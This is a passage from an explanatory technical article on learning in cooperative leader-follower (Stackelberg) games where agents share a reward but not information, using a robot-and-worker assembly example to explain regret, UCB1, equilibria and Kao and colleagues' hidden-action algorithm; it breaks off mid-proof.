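# Leader-follower coordination when the two agents share a reward but not their information

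## The setting: one shared reward, a fixed order of moves, unequal information

In a cooperative leader-follower game, two agents work for the same reward and act in a fixed order. The leader acts first, and the follower sees the leader's action before acting. Both agents receive the full reward, so neither gains from the other's mistakes. Game theorists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who used it to describe rival firms rather than cooperating agents.

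The game would be trivial if both agents knew everything. It is difficult because of the information structure, meaning who observes what, and when. The follower always sees the leader's action, but the leader may never see the follower's. In other cases, the follower may know what earns the reward while the leader has to work it out. *Decentralized Cooperative Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Information Structure* (Kao, Wei and Subramanian, 2022) gives an example from wireless networks, where a primary user allocates its radio resources first and a secondary user then fits its own transmissions around that choice.

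### One round of the game

Take a robot and a worker at an assembly bench. The robot sets a part down in either the left or the right fixture. The worker looks at where the part lies and finishes the job with screws or with glue. An inspector passes the piece (reward 1, for both) or rejects it (reward 0, for both). The robot is the leader and its placement is the action $a$. The worker is the follower and the choice of fastening is the action $b$. The expected shared reward is $h(a,b)$, which here is just the probability that the piece passes:

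| | Screws | Glue |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Right** | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The team optimum, the pair of actions with the highest expected reward, is left and screws. The worker's best response is screws if the part is on the left and glue if it is on the right. Let $\bar h(a) = \max_b h(a,b)$ be the value of a placement when the worker best-responds. Here $\bar h(\text{left}) = 0.9$ and $\bar h(\text{right}) = 0.6$, so a robot that knew both values and trusted the worker would go left. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example, in which a robot chooses where to drop off goods and a human expert carries them to the right destination.

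At least one of the agents starts without this table. The pair plays $T$ rounds, and round $t$ yields a reward

$$r_t = h(a_t, b_t) + z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is noise that averages to zero. On the bench the noise is the luck of a single piece: one in ten fails even with the best pair of actions, so one rejection is weak evidence of anything.

### Learning from noisy rewards

A robot acting without the worker faces a multi-armed bandit problem if it repeatedly chooses among $K$ actions with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the action it takes. It has to divide its rounds between trying actions it knows little about and repeating the one that looks best so far. In the basic problem, a choice doesn't affect later options, so the only reason to take an action that looks worse is to learn from it.

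The usual measure of a learner's performance is its regret, which is the expected reward from taking the best action in every round minus the expected reward of the actions it took. Suppose one action gives an average reward of 0.9 and the other 0.7. A robot that chooses by coin toss loses an average of 0.1 per round, so its regret is 1,000 after 10,000 rounds and 100,000 after a million. This regret is linear, meaning it grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because the robot never learns to choose better. If a learner's regret after $T$ rounds is instead $10\sqrt{T}$, it is also 1,000 after 10,000 rounds but only 10,000 after a million, so the average loss per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Whenever regret grows more slowly than $T$ (sublinear regret), the average loss goes to zero, and in that sense learning succeeds.

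An algorithm with sublinear regret may still learn too slowly to be useful. With regret of $T^{0.99}$, for example, halving the average loss takes $2^{100}$ times as many rounds. Zhao and colleagues therefore also state their results as sample complexity, the smallest number of rounds $T$ at which total regret is at most $\epsilon T$, for a chosen loss level $\epsilon$. With regret of $10\sqrt T$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the sample complexity is a million rounds.

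Most of the algorithms for these games descend from one simple bandit rule. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, called their version UCB1, for "upper confidence bound". The learner tries every action once. After that it computes an index for each action and takes the action with the highest index:

$$\text{index}(a) = \hat\mu(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n(a)}}.$$

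Here $\hat\mu(a)$ is the average reward of action $a$ so far, $n(a)$ is the number of times the learner has taken it, and $t$ is the number of rounds played. The square root is the optimism bonus, which shrinks as the learner takes the action more often.

Suppose the robot has played 100 rounds, 90 on the left with an average of 0.60 and 10 on the right with an average of 0.50. The bonus is $\sqrt{9.21/90} \approx 0.32$ for left and $\sqrt{9.21/10} \approx 0.96$ for right. Adding these to the averages gives indices of 0.92 and 1.46, so the robot goes right, even though right has the lower average. If both averages stayed the same, the robot would go right 44 times in a row before left had the higher index again.

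The bonus comes from a standard inequality about averages of bounded random quantities. For rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that the average of a given number of tries falls short of the true mean by more than the bonus is at most $t^{-4}$, so the index almost always overestimates the true value. A bad action can then be chosen only while its bonus is big enough to cover its gap $\Delta$, the difference between its mean and the best mean. Auer and colleagues show that this stops after about $8 \ln T / \Delta^2$ tries. Each try adds $\Delta$ to the regret, so a bad action adds about $8 \ln T / \Delta$ in total. With a gap of 0.2, their full bound is about 369 after 10,000 rounds and about 553 after a million. Lai and Robbins had already proved in 1985 that a good learner's regret must grow at least logarithmically, so no other rule can improve on this rate of growth.

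The bound gets worse as the gap shrinks, even though near-ties are harmless. Actions with gaps below some $\Delta$ add at most $\Delta T$ to the regret in total, and the remaining actions add on the order of $K \ln T/\Delta$. Balancing the two amounts gives a bound of order $\sqrt{KT \ln T}$ that holds whatever the gaps are. Results in this field therefore tend to include both a gap-dependent logarithmic bound and a square-root bound that holds for all gaps.

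When the worker is back in the problem and the robot sees only whether pieces pass, the reward after "left" no longer has a fixed average, because it depends on what the worker does with the part. While the worker is still choosing between screws and glue at random, left passes half the time ((0.9 + 0.1)/2) and right passes 55% of the time. A robot that trusted these averages would settle on the right-hand fixture, which is the wrong one. Kao and colleagues describe a low reward as ambiguous, because it can mean that the leader chose badly, or that the leader chose well and the follower chose badly. A leader that can't see the follower's reply generally can't tell which. The worker's problem is easier, because once the part is on the left, choosing between screws and glue is an ordinary two-action bandit.

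### Two ways to count the loss

With two agents, there are two sensible ways to define regret. Joint regret is the total reward the pair failed to earn, which is the sum over rounds of $h(a^*,b^*) - h(a_t,b_t)$, where $(a^*, b^*)$ is the team optimum. Kao and colleagues bound this quantity. Leader's regret counts only the loss from the leader's choices, valuing each choice as if the follower had best-responded. It is the sum over rounds of $\bar h(a^*) - \bar h(a_t)$, and Zhao and colleagues use it under the name Stackelberg regret.

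Here are ten rounds at the bench, grouped by what happened, with the expected loss per round under each measure:

| Rounds | Robot | Worker | Joint loss per round | Leader's loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | left | glue | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | left | screws | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | glue | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | right | screws | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| **Total over 10 rounds** | | | **4.2** | **0.9** |

The robot did rather well and the team did badly. The missing 3.3 is the worker's share, and the split is exact in every round:

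$$h(a^*,b^*) - h(a_t,b_t) = \big[\bar h(a^*) - \bar h(a_t)\big] + \big[\bar h(a_t) - h(a_t,b_t)\big].$$

The first bracket is the leader's loss. The second is the follower's loss from not best-responding to $a_t$. Kao and colleagues use the same separation in their proofs, where the follower's part is small because they require the follower to run a good bandit algorithm of its own. If the follower always best-responds, the second bracket is zero and the two regrets are equal. If the follower is still learning, the leader's regret can be low even when many parts are rejected.

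Leader's regret can favor the worse move when the follower is imperfect and does not improve. If a worker only ever uses glue, the robot does best by going right, which earns 0.6. Yet its leader's regret is 0.3 a round for going right and zero for going left, where nine pieces in ten would fail. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) avoids this by comparing the leader with the best it could achieve given how the follower actually responds. For a follower that best-responds, this measure agrees with the other two.

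### Who sees what

Theorists have mostly studied three information structures. In "hidden action", the leader never sees what the follower did. In "hidden reward", the follower knows the function $h$ and the leader does not. Hidden reward has two versions, depending on whether the leader sees the rewards as they arrive.

| Information structure | What the leader sees after each round | What the follower knows at the start | Who has to learn | Analysed by |
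|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden action | the reward, but not the reply | nothing about $h$ | both agents | Kao and colleagues |
| Hidden reward, payoffs visible | the reply and the noisy reward | all of $h$ | the leader | Zhao and colleagues |
| Hidden reward, payoffs never visible | the reply only | all of $h$ | the leader, from replies alone | Kleine Büning and colleagues |

Under hidden action, the agents have to explore together but can't discuss it. The worker can discover that screws suit the left fixture only if the robot keeps putting parts there, even through a stretch of poor results that the robot can't explain.

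When the reward function is hidden from the leader but payoffs are visible, the follower is omniscient, meaning that it knows the true reward function and always best-responds. The robot then has two sources of evidence, the inspector's verdict and the worker's choice of fastening. Zhao and colleagues allow the leader's observation of the follower's reply to be noisy. They also analyze the case where the leader doesn't see the reply, which lets them measure how much the observation is worth.

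The bench example is too simple if the robot never hears the verdict. Seeing the worker use screws on the left and glue on the right, the robot learns which fastening is better in each fixture, but not which fixture is better, because no reply compares the two. The leader can learn about its own choice from the replies only when the situations are linked. Kleine Büning and colleagues link them by using tasks with many steps, in which the same unknown reward function over states applies whatever the leader does, and both agents know how their actions move them between states. In their example, the leader unlocks doors in a maze for a person heading to a target that the leader doesn't know. The person's route through one layout is evidence about the target, which matters for every other layout. Their leader also commits to a whole policy at the start of each episode, and the follower sees the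 policy before responding.

Zhao and colleagues assume that the follower is myopic, meaning that it chooses for the current round only and ignores what the leader will learn from its choice. Most researchers who study learning in Stackelberg games assume the same, including in games where interests differ. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) defends the assumption for online platforms and security games, where followers plausibly maximise their immediate payoff. The assumption is less obvious for a worker who shares the robot's goal and will work with it again tomorrow, because such a worker might accept a few bad pieces to teach the robot.

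The fixed order of moves is also part of the information structure, because a follower who sees the leader's action can react to it. By contrast, *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards and Information Asymmetry* (Feng, Parada and colleagues, 2026) studies teams with a common goal whose members all choose at the same moment and rely on a protocol agreed before play begins.

### How this differs from hidden action in economics

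Economists also speak of hidden action, and they mean a different problem. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, set out the standard model. A principal hires an agent, the agent picks an action and bears its cost, and the principal collects the reward and sees only the outcome. In their running example the agent has three actions, which cost 0, 1 and 2 and bring the principal 0, 4 and 6 on average. An unpaid agent takes the free action and the principal gets nothing. Economists call this moral hazard, and the remedy is a payment that depends on the outcome. The best contract here pays 3 if the most valuable outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. The agent then takes the costliest action, and the principal keeps 3.5 on average after paying. (The agent is in fact indifferent between the two costly actions under this contract,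 and the convention is that he breaks the tie in the principal's favour.)

Suppose instead that both wanted the same thing, reward minus cost. The three actions would then be worth 0, 3 and 4, and the agent would take the third without any payment, whether or not the principal could see it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a popular account of that year's economics prize, makes the same point about employment. The incentive problem arises only when interests conflict and observation is imperfect, and an employee who always acted in both parties' interest could be paid a fixed salary.

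The agent in this friendlier version would still have to know that the third action is worth 4. In the basic contract model, the principal knows every cost and probability and only has to design payments that make the agent want the right thing. In the cooperative leader-follower game, the agents already want the right thing, but at least one of them doesn't know what the actions are worth. They face a problem of inference and, when both are learning, of coordinated exploration, and no payment scheme would help with either.

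Sharing a reward also removes the reason to hide information. *The Complexity of Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2020) separates moral hazard from two problems in which one party knows something that the other doesn't. In screening, the less informed party moves, like a seller who sets up an auction without knowing what the buyers would pay. In signalling, the better informed party moves, like the seller of a used car. The auction seller can't just ask buyers for their valuations, because a buyer who admitted to a high one would risk paying more. A worker who shares the reward and knows that the left fixture is better has no such reason to keep quiet, but may still struggle to pass this on in the settings Zhao and colleagues have in mind, where direct communication is hard, unreliable or forbidden.

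Members of a team can split their proceeds without sharing a reward in the sense used here. According to the Academy's account, Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that when a firm divides its whole income among the members of a team, they will generally put in too little effort, because each is tempted to free-ride on the others' work. For the robot and the worker to share a reward, the worker's fatigue has to count in $h$ for both of them or for neither. If it counts only for the worker, they have a moral hazard problem as well as the learning problem.

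## Stackelberg equilibrium when both agents want the same thing

A Stackelberg equilibrium is a pair of actions. The follower's action is a best response to the leader's, and the leader's action is the one that earns it most, given that the follower will best-respond to whatever it does. On the assembly bench the equilibrium is left and screws, which is also the team optimum. The two coincide in every game with a shared reward. Take any pair of actions $(a,b)$, let $a^*$ be the leader's action with the highest $\bar h$, and let $b^*$ be a best response to it. Then

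$$h(a,b) \le \bar h(a) \le \bar h(a^*) = h(a^*,b^*).$$

The first inequality holds because $\bar h(a)$ is the most that any reply to $a$ can earn, and the second because $a^*$ maximises $\bar h$. So no pair of actions earns more than the equilibrium. Conversely, every team optimum is an equilibrium, because the follower's action must be a best response and the leader's action must maximise $\bar h$, or another pair would earn more.

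The first inequality depends on the shared reward. If the follower maximised something else, its best response to $a$ could be very bad for the leader, and the leader might have to give up its favourite pair of actions because the follower would never play its part.

### Ties and coin tosses

With separate rewards, the definition doesn't settle which action the follower takes when it has several best responses. Suppose the firm pays the worker per piece handled, so that screws and glue are worth the same to the worker, while the robot's reward still depends on the inspector. Both fastenings are then best responses to "left", but the robot's expected reward is 0.9 from one and 0.1 from the other. Under optimistic tie-breaking, the follower picks the best response that gives the leader the highest reward, and under pessimistic tie-breaking, the one that gives the leader the lowest. Gan, Han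 and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, describe the optimistic version as standard. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games*, mainly use the pessimistic version because it gives the leader a worst-case guarantee.

When the reward is shared, two replies that tie for the follower also tie for the leader, so both tie-breaking conventions give $\bar h(a)$. Ties between the leader's own actions are also harmless. If left and right were equally good, the robot could pick either, and the worker would see its choice.

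Random choices are another complication that goes away. If the follower sees the leader's action before replying, the leader never needs to randomise, whatever the rewards are. It may need to if it announces only the probabilities and the follower has to reply before learning how the draw came out. Bai and colleagues illustrate this with a game from Conitzer and Sandholm, in which the leader's reward comes first in each cell:

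| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Action 2** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If the leader always takes action 1, the follower chooses reply 1 and the leader earns 2. If the leader always takes action 2, the follower chooses reply 2 and the leader earns 3. But if the leader randomizes, taking action 1 with a probability just under one half, the follower still prefers reply 2 and the leader earns almost 3.5 on average. This works because the follower doesn't know which action the leader took. If it knew the leader had taken action 1, it would switch to reply 1.

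An agent that shares the follower's reward has no reason to do this. If the leader takes action $a$ with probability $p(a)$ and the follower sees only the probabilities, the best they can earn is

$$\max_b \sum_a p(a)\,h(a,b) \;\le\; \sum_a p(a)\,\bar h(a) \;\le\; \bar h(a^*).$$

Suppose the robot places the part by coin toss. A worker who can't see the result should use screws and expects 0.7. A worker who can see it expects 0.75, the average of 0.9 and 0.6. Both are worse than a robot that simply goes left. (A robot that doesn't yet know the table may still randomise in order to explore, but then it is paying for information.)

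### When both agents choose at once

Now suppose the worker has to pick up screws or glue before seeing where the part lies. The usual solution concept for simultaneous choices is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions in which neither agent can gain by changing its own action alone. Left and screws is a Nash equilibrium with a reward of 0.9, and right and glue is another with a reward of 0.6. From right and glue, the reward would fall to 0.1 if only the robot switched to the left, and to 0.5 if only the worker switched to screws. Both agents would prefer left and screws, but they would have to switch at the same time to get there.

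If the robot moves before the worker, it can make the first change by itself. It compares 0.9 with 0.6 and goes left. The worker then sees the part there and reaches for the screws.

A team optimum is always a Nash equilibrium, which *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) calls obvious and credits to Marschak and Radner. But a Nash equilibrium need not be a team optimum, and *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) gives an example in which the gap between the two can be arbitrarily large. The gap can also be made large in the bench example. If the right-hand fixture passed no parts with screws and 11% with glue, right and glue would still be a Nash equilibrium, because changing only the fixture would lower the pass rate to 10% and changing only the fastener would lower it to zero.

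*Bridging MARL to SARL* (2026) proves that when the agents have identical rewards, a Stackelberg equilibrium gives them at least as much reward as any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In a single-round game written as a table of rewards, this follows immediately because the Stackelberg equilibrium yields the largest entry, while a Nash equilibrium yields one of the entries, or an average of several if the agents randomise.

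Poor Nash equilibria are common in games with a shared reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Bi-level Actor-Critic for Multi-agent Coordination*, drew random tables with ten actions for each agent and varied the correlation between the two agents' rewards, with 2,000 tables at each setting. When the rewards were identical or highly correlated, both agents earned more in the Stackelberg equilibrium than in the average Nash equilibrium. The number of Nash equilibria also rose with the correlation, as a short calculation explains. With a shared reward, a cell is a Nash equilibrium in non-random actions if it is the highest of the 19 cells in its row and column, so a random table has 100/19, or about 5.3, on average. With independent rewards, the cell has to be the best of ten for each agent separately, so the average is one.

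Moving first can also be valuable when interests differ, but for a different reason. In another of their examples, the leader earns 20 in the Stackelberg equilibrium, but could earn 30 by changing its action if the follower's reply stayed the same. The leader does well only because it can't take its move back. A leader with a shared reward has no reason to change its action, which is already the best one against the follower's reply.

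The order of moves doesn't by itself remove the poor equilibrium. If the worker again uses glue wherever the part lies, the robot does best to go right, where glue is the correct choice. Neither agent can gain by changing its plan alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium even when the robot moves first. The Stackelberg equilibrium rules it out by requiring a best response to every leader action, including those the leader never takes. A worker who has never handled a part on the left may not meet that requirement. Bai and colleagues note that their Stackelberg equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the ordered game, but that existing methods for finding Nash equilibria don't let the user choose which one they find.

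Trained agents that decide one after the other usually find the optimal equilibrium. *Inducing Stackelberg Equilibrium through Spatio-Temporal Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests this on Penalty, a cooperative game devised by Claus and Boutilier in 1998 in which failing to coordinate can bring a large penalty. Even when the penalty was −100, the agents converged to the optimal value with 93% probability.

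The advantage of a Stackelberg equilibrium is clearest when the agents share a reward. In *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, Jeong and Lee (2026) say that having several equilibria to choose from is one obstacle to proving that Nash-based learning converges. Yet they consider Stackelberg learning even harder to analyse in games with many steps and unequal rewards, because the leader chooses its action from value estimates that are still changing, and each new action can change the follower's best reply.

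### Small errors by the follower

No real follower best-responds perfectly, so suppose that every reply earns within $\epsilon$ of the best one in expected reward. The leader can then expect at least $\bar h(a) - \epsilon$ after any action $a$. The team-optimal action $a^*$ therefore earns at least $\bar h(a^*) - \epsilon$, so the best action against these replies loses at most $\epsilon$ compared with the team optimum. Bai and colleagues prove this in an appendix. The leader doesn't need to know which errors the follower makes, or why.

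If the errors are large, the leader may lose less than the bound allows. On the bench, $\epsilon = 0.8$ is enough to allow glue on the left, so in the worst case left is worth 0.1 and right is worth 0.5. A robot that expected the worst case would go right and lose 0.4, which is half the bound.

With unequal rewards the guarantee fails completely. The following game is adapted from one in the same paper, with the leader's reward first:

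| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Risky** | 1, 0.005 | 0, 0 |
| **Safe** | 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 1 |

After the risky action, the follower slightly prefers reply 1. A leader that relies on this preference takes the risky action and expects a reward of 1. If the follower errs, it loses 0.005 and the leader loses its whole reward. To guard against an error of that size, the leader has to take the safe action and accept 0.5. If the safe action gave the leader only 0.01, the leader would lose at least 99% of its reward to the follower's tiny error, whichever action it took.

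### Learning the equilibrium from noisy rewards

A learner makes small errors of this kind whenever it estimates rewards from a finite sample. Bai and colleagues show that when the agents' rewards differ, some of the resulting loss is unavoidable, even if the learner controls both agents, can try any pair of actions, and sees both noisy rewards. After trying actions, the learner has to name a good one for the leader.

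The proof uses two nearly identical games. After the risky action, the follower's average reward is $(1+\delta)/2$ for one reply and $(1-\delta)/2$ for the other, and the second game swaps the two. The risky action is worth 1 to the leader in one game and 0 in the other, while the safe action is worth 0.5 in both. A learner that can't tell the games apart will be wrong by 0.5 in at least one of them. For any sample size $n$, setting $\delta = 1/\sqrt{13.5\,n}$ makes this error occur with probability at least one third. With a million samples, the follower's average rewards for the two replies differ by less than 0.0003.

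The result concerns the worst game for each sample size. In any one of these games, $\delta$ is fixed and enough samples will reveal the better reply, but no single sample size is enough for all of them.

Bai and colleagues therefore measure how much the leader can lose when the follower's replies are slightly worse than the best. Their gap is the leader's best guaranteed reward against exact best responses, minus its best guaranteed reward against replies within $\epsilon$ of the best. If the leader has $A$ actions and the follower has $B$, about $AB/\epsilon^2$ samples are enough to find a leader action whose loss is at most the gap plus $\epsilon$, and no algorithm can do with fewer, up to logarithmic factors. In the worst games the gap is at least 0.5 however small $\epsilon$ is. When the reward is shared, a reply within $\epsilon$ of the best lowers the leader's reward by at most $\epsilon$,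 so the gap is at most $\epsilon$. The total loss is then at most $2\epsilon$, and taking more samples lowers this bound. Kao and colleagues also note that the unavoidable loss seen in the worst games doesn't arise in their team problem.

Gan and colleagues bound the leader's loss in games where the rewards differ and the leader can commit to probabilities. They define an inducibility gap $\Delta$, the largest margin such that for every reply the leader has some mix of actions that makes that reply the follower's best by at least $\Delta$. If the follower's errors lower its own reward by less than $\delta$, and $\delta < \Delta$, the leader can limit its loss to $\delta/\Delta$ on a reward scale from 0 to 1. To do so, it adds to its strategy a small share of the mix that strongly favours the reply it wants. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, the leader loses at most 0.1, ten times the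 limit on the follower's loss. The bound does not apply to the two games above, where $\Delta$ is zero because no mix makes the worse reply strictly better. With a shared reward, the leader needs neither the margin nor the added mix, and the follower's error lowers both agents' reward by the same amount.

Bai and colleagues ask only how good the final recommendation is. Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games*, let the two agents learn separately and add up what each loses along the way. They first compare each agent with its own reward in the Stackelberg equilibrium, and show that for any pair of algorithms there is a game in which at least one agent has linear regret. Their proof also uses twin games, which differ in one number:

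| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 0.6, $\delta$ | 0.2, 0 (in the twin: 0.2, $2\delta$) |
| **Action 2** | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 |

In the original game, the follower answers action 1 with reply 1, and the leader's equilibrium reward is 0.6. In the twin, the follower would answer action 1 with reply 2, so the leader does better with action 2, and the follower's equilibrium reward is 0.6. If $\delta$ is around $1/\sqrt{T}$, the agents can't reliably tell the games apart in $T$ rounds, so they must play similarly in both. If they mostly use action 2, the leader falls short by at least 0.1 a round in the original. If they mostly use action 1, the follower gets almost nothing in the twin.

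Donahue and colleagues conclude that the benchmark asks too much, and replace it with one that tolerates errors. For a leader with reward function $u$, it is

$$\inf_{\epsilon \le \gamma}\Big[\max_a \min_{b \in B_\epsilon(a)} u(a,b) + \epsilon\Big],$$

where $B_\epsilon(a)$ is the set of replies within $\epsilon$ of the follower's best, and $\gamma$ is the largest error the benchmark allows for. The inner part is what the leader can secure against the worst of these replies. The added $\epsilon$ stops the benchmark from excusing a large loss with a large assumed error unless the assumption really lowers what the leader can secure. In the original game above, an error of $\delta$ is enough to allow reply 2 after action 1, so the leader's benchmark drops from 0.6 to $0.5 + \delta$. Action 2 now satisfies both agents, apart from that $\delta$. The follower's benchmark makes a similar allowance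 for the leader's errors.

Against these benchmarks, both agents can keep their regret to about $T^{2/3}$, and no pair of algorithms can improve on that rate in the worst case. Ignoring constants, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 after a million rounds, while $\sqrt T$ is 1,000. Regret grows faster than $\sqrt T$ because the agents have to test a pair of actions that is very bad for the leader. In the games behind the lower bound, they must try this pair about $1/\delta^2$ times to find out which game they are in, and the leader loses about half a point each time. If they don't find out, one of them loses on the order of $\delta$ in every round. With $\delta = T^{-1/3}$, the total loss is on the order of $T^{2/3}$ in either case.

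The difficulty disappears if the agents agree on which outcomes differ substantially. Donahue and colleagues measure this by comparing how much each agent's reward differs between the same two outcomes, and taking the largest ratio of one difference to the other. For a shared reward the ratio is 1, and both agents can then achieve regret of about $\sqrt T$ against the original Stackelberg benchmark. A team therefore doesn't need the relaxed benchmark, which addresses conflicting interests.

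### A follower that errs often

All these guarantees limit how much the team loses. They don't say that the leader should keep taking the team-optimal action. Suppose a leader has two actions and the follower has two replies to each:

| | Right reply | Wrong reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Fragile** | 1 | 0 |
| **Robust** | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The team earns the most when the leader takes the fragile action and the follower gives the right reply. If the follower picks the wrong reply 30% of the time, the fragile action earns 0.7 on average and the robust one earns 0.8. The leader should therefore avoid the fragile action until the follower's error rate falls below 20%.

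This is consistent with the $\epsilon$ bound, which also holds for average errors. The follower's replies to the fragile action fall short of the best reply by 0.3 on average, so a leader that knows the error rate should lose at most 0.3. It loses 0.2 by choosing the robust action. The team-optimal action is guaranteed to remain the best choice only if the average shortfall after it is smaller than its margin over the next-best action. Here the margin is 0.2, which is smaller than the shortfall. On the bench the margin is 0.3, and a worker who errs 30% of the time falls short by 0.24 on average when the robot goes left. The robot should therefore still go left, where it earns 0.66 against 0.57 on the right.

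The answer also depends on how the leader models errors. Gan and colleagues distinguish worst-case models, which limit how much reward an error can lose, from probabilistic models, which describe how often the follower makes each error. A leader using a worst-case model that allows for errors of up to 0.5 would take the fragile action, because the wrong reply loses 1 and the model therefore excludes it. That model poorly describes a follower who makes this mistake three times in ten. A common probabilistic alternative is quantal response, in which the follower chooses better replies more often but doesn't always choose the best one.

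With such a follower, "equilibrium" can mean two things. The Stackelberg equilibrium is still the fragile action and the right reply, but it now describes what the pair could achieve if the follower stopped making mistakes. It doesn't predict what they will do, and it isn't good advice for the leader today. The leader's best choice is the action with the highest average reward given the follower's actual behaviour, which the leader may have to learn. Only the leader is then acting optimally, since the follower could still improve the team's reward by replying better. The result is an equilibrium only in a weaker sense that treats the follower's pattern of errors as a fixed part of the game.

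If the follower makes fewer errors with practice, the leader may have a reason to take the fragile action early. Suppose the error rate stays at 30% for the first 1,000 rounds of practice on that action and then drops to zero. Over those rounds, the team earns 100 points less than it would have with the robust action. After that, it earns 0.2 points more per round, so it makes up the loss in another 500 rounds.

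## Learning when the leader cannot see the follower's action

Kao and colleagues study the case where the leader cannot see the follower's action. The leader has $A$ actions and the follower has $B$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agents can't exchange messages but aim to keep their joint regret low.

Suppose that the choice of fastening on the assembly bench matters only on the left:

| | Screws | Glue |
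|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Right** | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The robot should place parts on the left. But while the worker is still trying screws and glue equally often, 50% of parts placed on the left pass, compared with 60% on the right, and the robot can't tell whether the lower rate on the left is due to the placement or the fastening. More data won't help, because 0.5 and 0.6 are the true average rewards of the two placements at this stage.

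If the worker is a competent learner, the ambiguity fades because the share of glue on the left falls and the average climbs towards 0.9. The robot therefore only has to keep going left for long enough, but deciding how long is difficult.

### A bonus that covers the follower's mistakes

The follower in Kao and colleagues' algorithm keeps a separate bandit learner for each leader action. The worker has one learner for parts on the left and another for parts on the right. Each learner faces an ordinary bandit problem with $B$ actions.

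The leader keeps a count $n(a)$ and an average reward $\hat\mu(a)$ for each of its own actions. A round then goes as follows:

1. The leader computes an index for each action and takes the action with the highest index.
2. The follower sees this action and takes the reply that its learner for that action recommends.
3. Both agents see the reward. The leader updates the count and average for its action, and the follower updates the one learner it used.

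The leader's index is

$$\text{index}(a) = \hat\mu(a) + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa B L}{n(a)}} + c\sqrt{\frac{L}{n(a)}}, \qquad L = \ln(T/\delta).$$

Here $\delta$ is the probability of failure that the agents accept, and $\kappa$ and $c$ are constants. The last term is the usual optimism bonus, up to constants, and allows for the average being low by chance. The middle term is new and allows for the follower's mistakes. It is larger than the last term by a factor of about $\sqrt B$.

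To see where it comes from, suppose the robot has gone left 40 times and the worker has used screws 20 times and glue 20 times. The left is worth 0.9 with the best reply, but the average is about 0.5. The missing 0.4 is exactly what the worker's mistakes have cost per round, since 20 uses of glue lost 0.8 each. Leaving noise aside, this holds for any leader action:

$$\bar h(a) - \hat\mu(a) = \frac{1}{n(a)}\sum_{\tau:\,a_\tau = a}\big[\bar h(a) - h(a,b_\tau)\big].$$

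The right-hand side is the follower's average regret after action $a$. The leader can't calculate it, because it doesn't see the replies. But a good bandit algorithm guarantees that total regret after $n$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{\kappa B n L}$. Dividing by $n$ gives the middle term, $\sqrt{\kappa B L/n}$. The leader therefore adds the largest average reward per round that it can have lost to the follower's mistakes. With a million rounds, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 1$, the middle term for the left after 40 tries is 0.96, which more than makes up for the missing 0.4.

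The larger bonus matters most when the follower has many replies to try. Suppose the worker has 100 fastenings. On the left, one passes 90% of parts and the other 99 pass 10%, while on the right every fastening still passes 60%. While the worker tries them in turn, the left passes about 11% of parts. A robot with the ordinary UCB1 bonus would go left only about 115 times in a million rounds. The worker could then try each fastening only about once, and about ten of the bad ones would pass their single test too. The robot would lose 0.3 in nearly every round. Waiting longer would hardly help, because the number of tries grows with the logarithm of $t$, so even 500 tries would take more than $10^{20}$ rounds.

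With the enlarged bonus and both constants set to 1, the robot would go left more than 7,000 times in a million rounds, even if the average there never rose. The worker could then try each fastening more than 70 times, enough to find one that passes 90% of parts. The average on the left would then rise, and the robot would go left because of that average and not only because of the bonus.

### Why the joint regret stays small

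Kao and colleagues prove their main theorem by bounding the loss in one round with a short chain of inequalities, then summing over rounds. Let $\beta_t(a)$ be the whole bonus, which is the sum of the last two terms of the index at round $t$. The proof uses the fact that, with probability at least $1 - O(\delta)$, the follower's regret guarantee holds after every leader action and at every time, and noise never moves an average by more than $c\sqrt{L/n}$.

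Start with the best leader action $a^*$. The follower's guarantee says that its past replies to $a^*$ can't have been much worse than the best reply, on average:

$$\bar h(a^*) \le \frac{1}{n_t(a^*)}\sum_{\tau<t:\,a_\tau=a^*} h(a^*,b_\tau) + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa B L}{n_t(a^*)}}.$$

The leader doesn't know the mean rewards in this sum, only the noisy ones. Replacing the means with the observed average costs at most $c\sqrt{L/n_t(a^*)}$, so

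$$\bar h(a^*) \le \hat\mu_t(a^*) + \beta_t(a^*).$$

The right-hand side is the index of $a^*$. The leader took $a_t$, so the index of $a_t$ was at least as high:

$$\bar h(a^*) \le \hat\mu_t(a_t) + \beta_t(a_t).$$

Now subtract the expected reward of the round, $h(a_t,b_t)$, from both sides, and add and subtract $\bar h(a_t)$ on the right. The left-hand side becomes the team's loss in round $t$:

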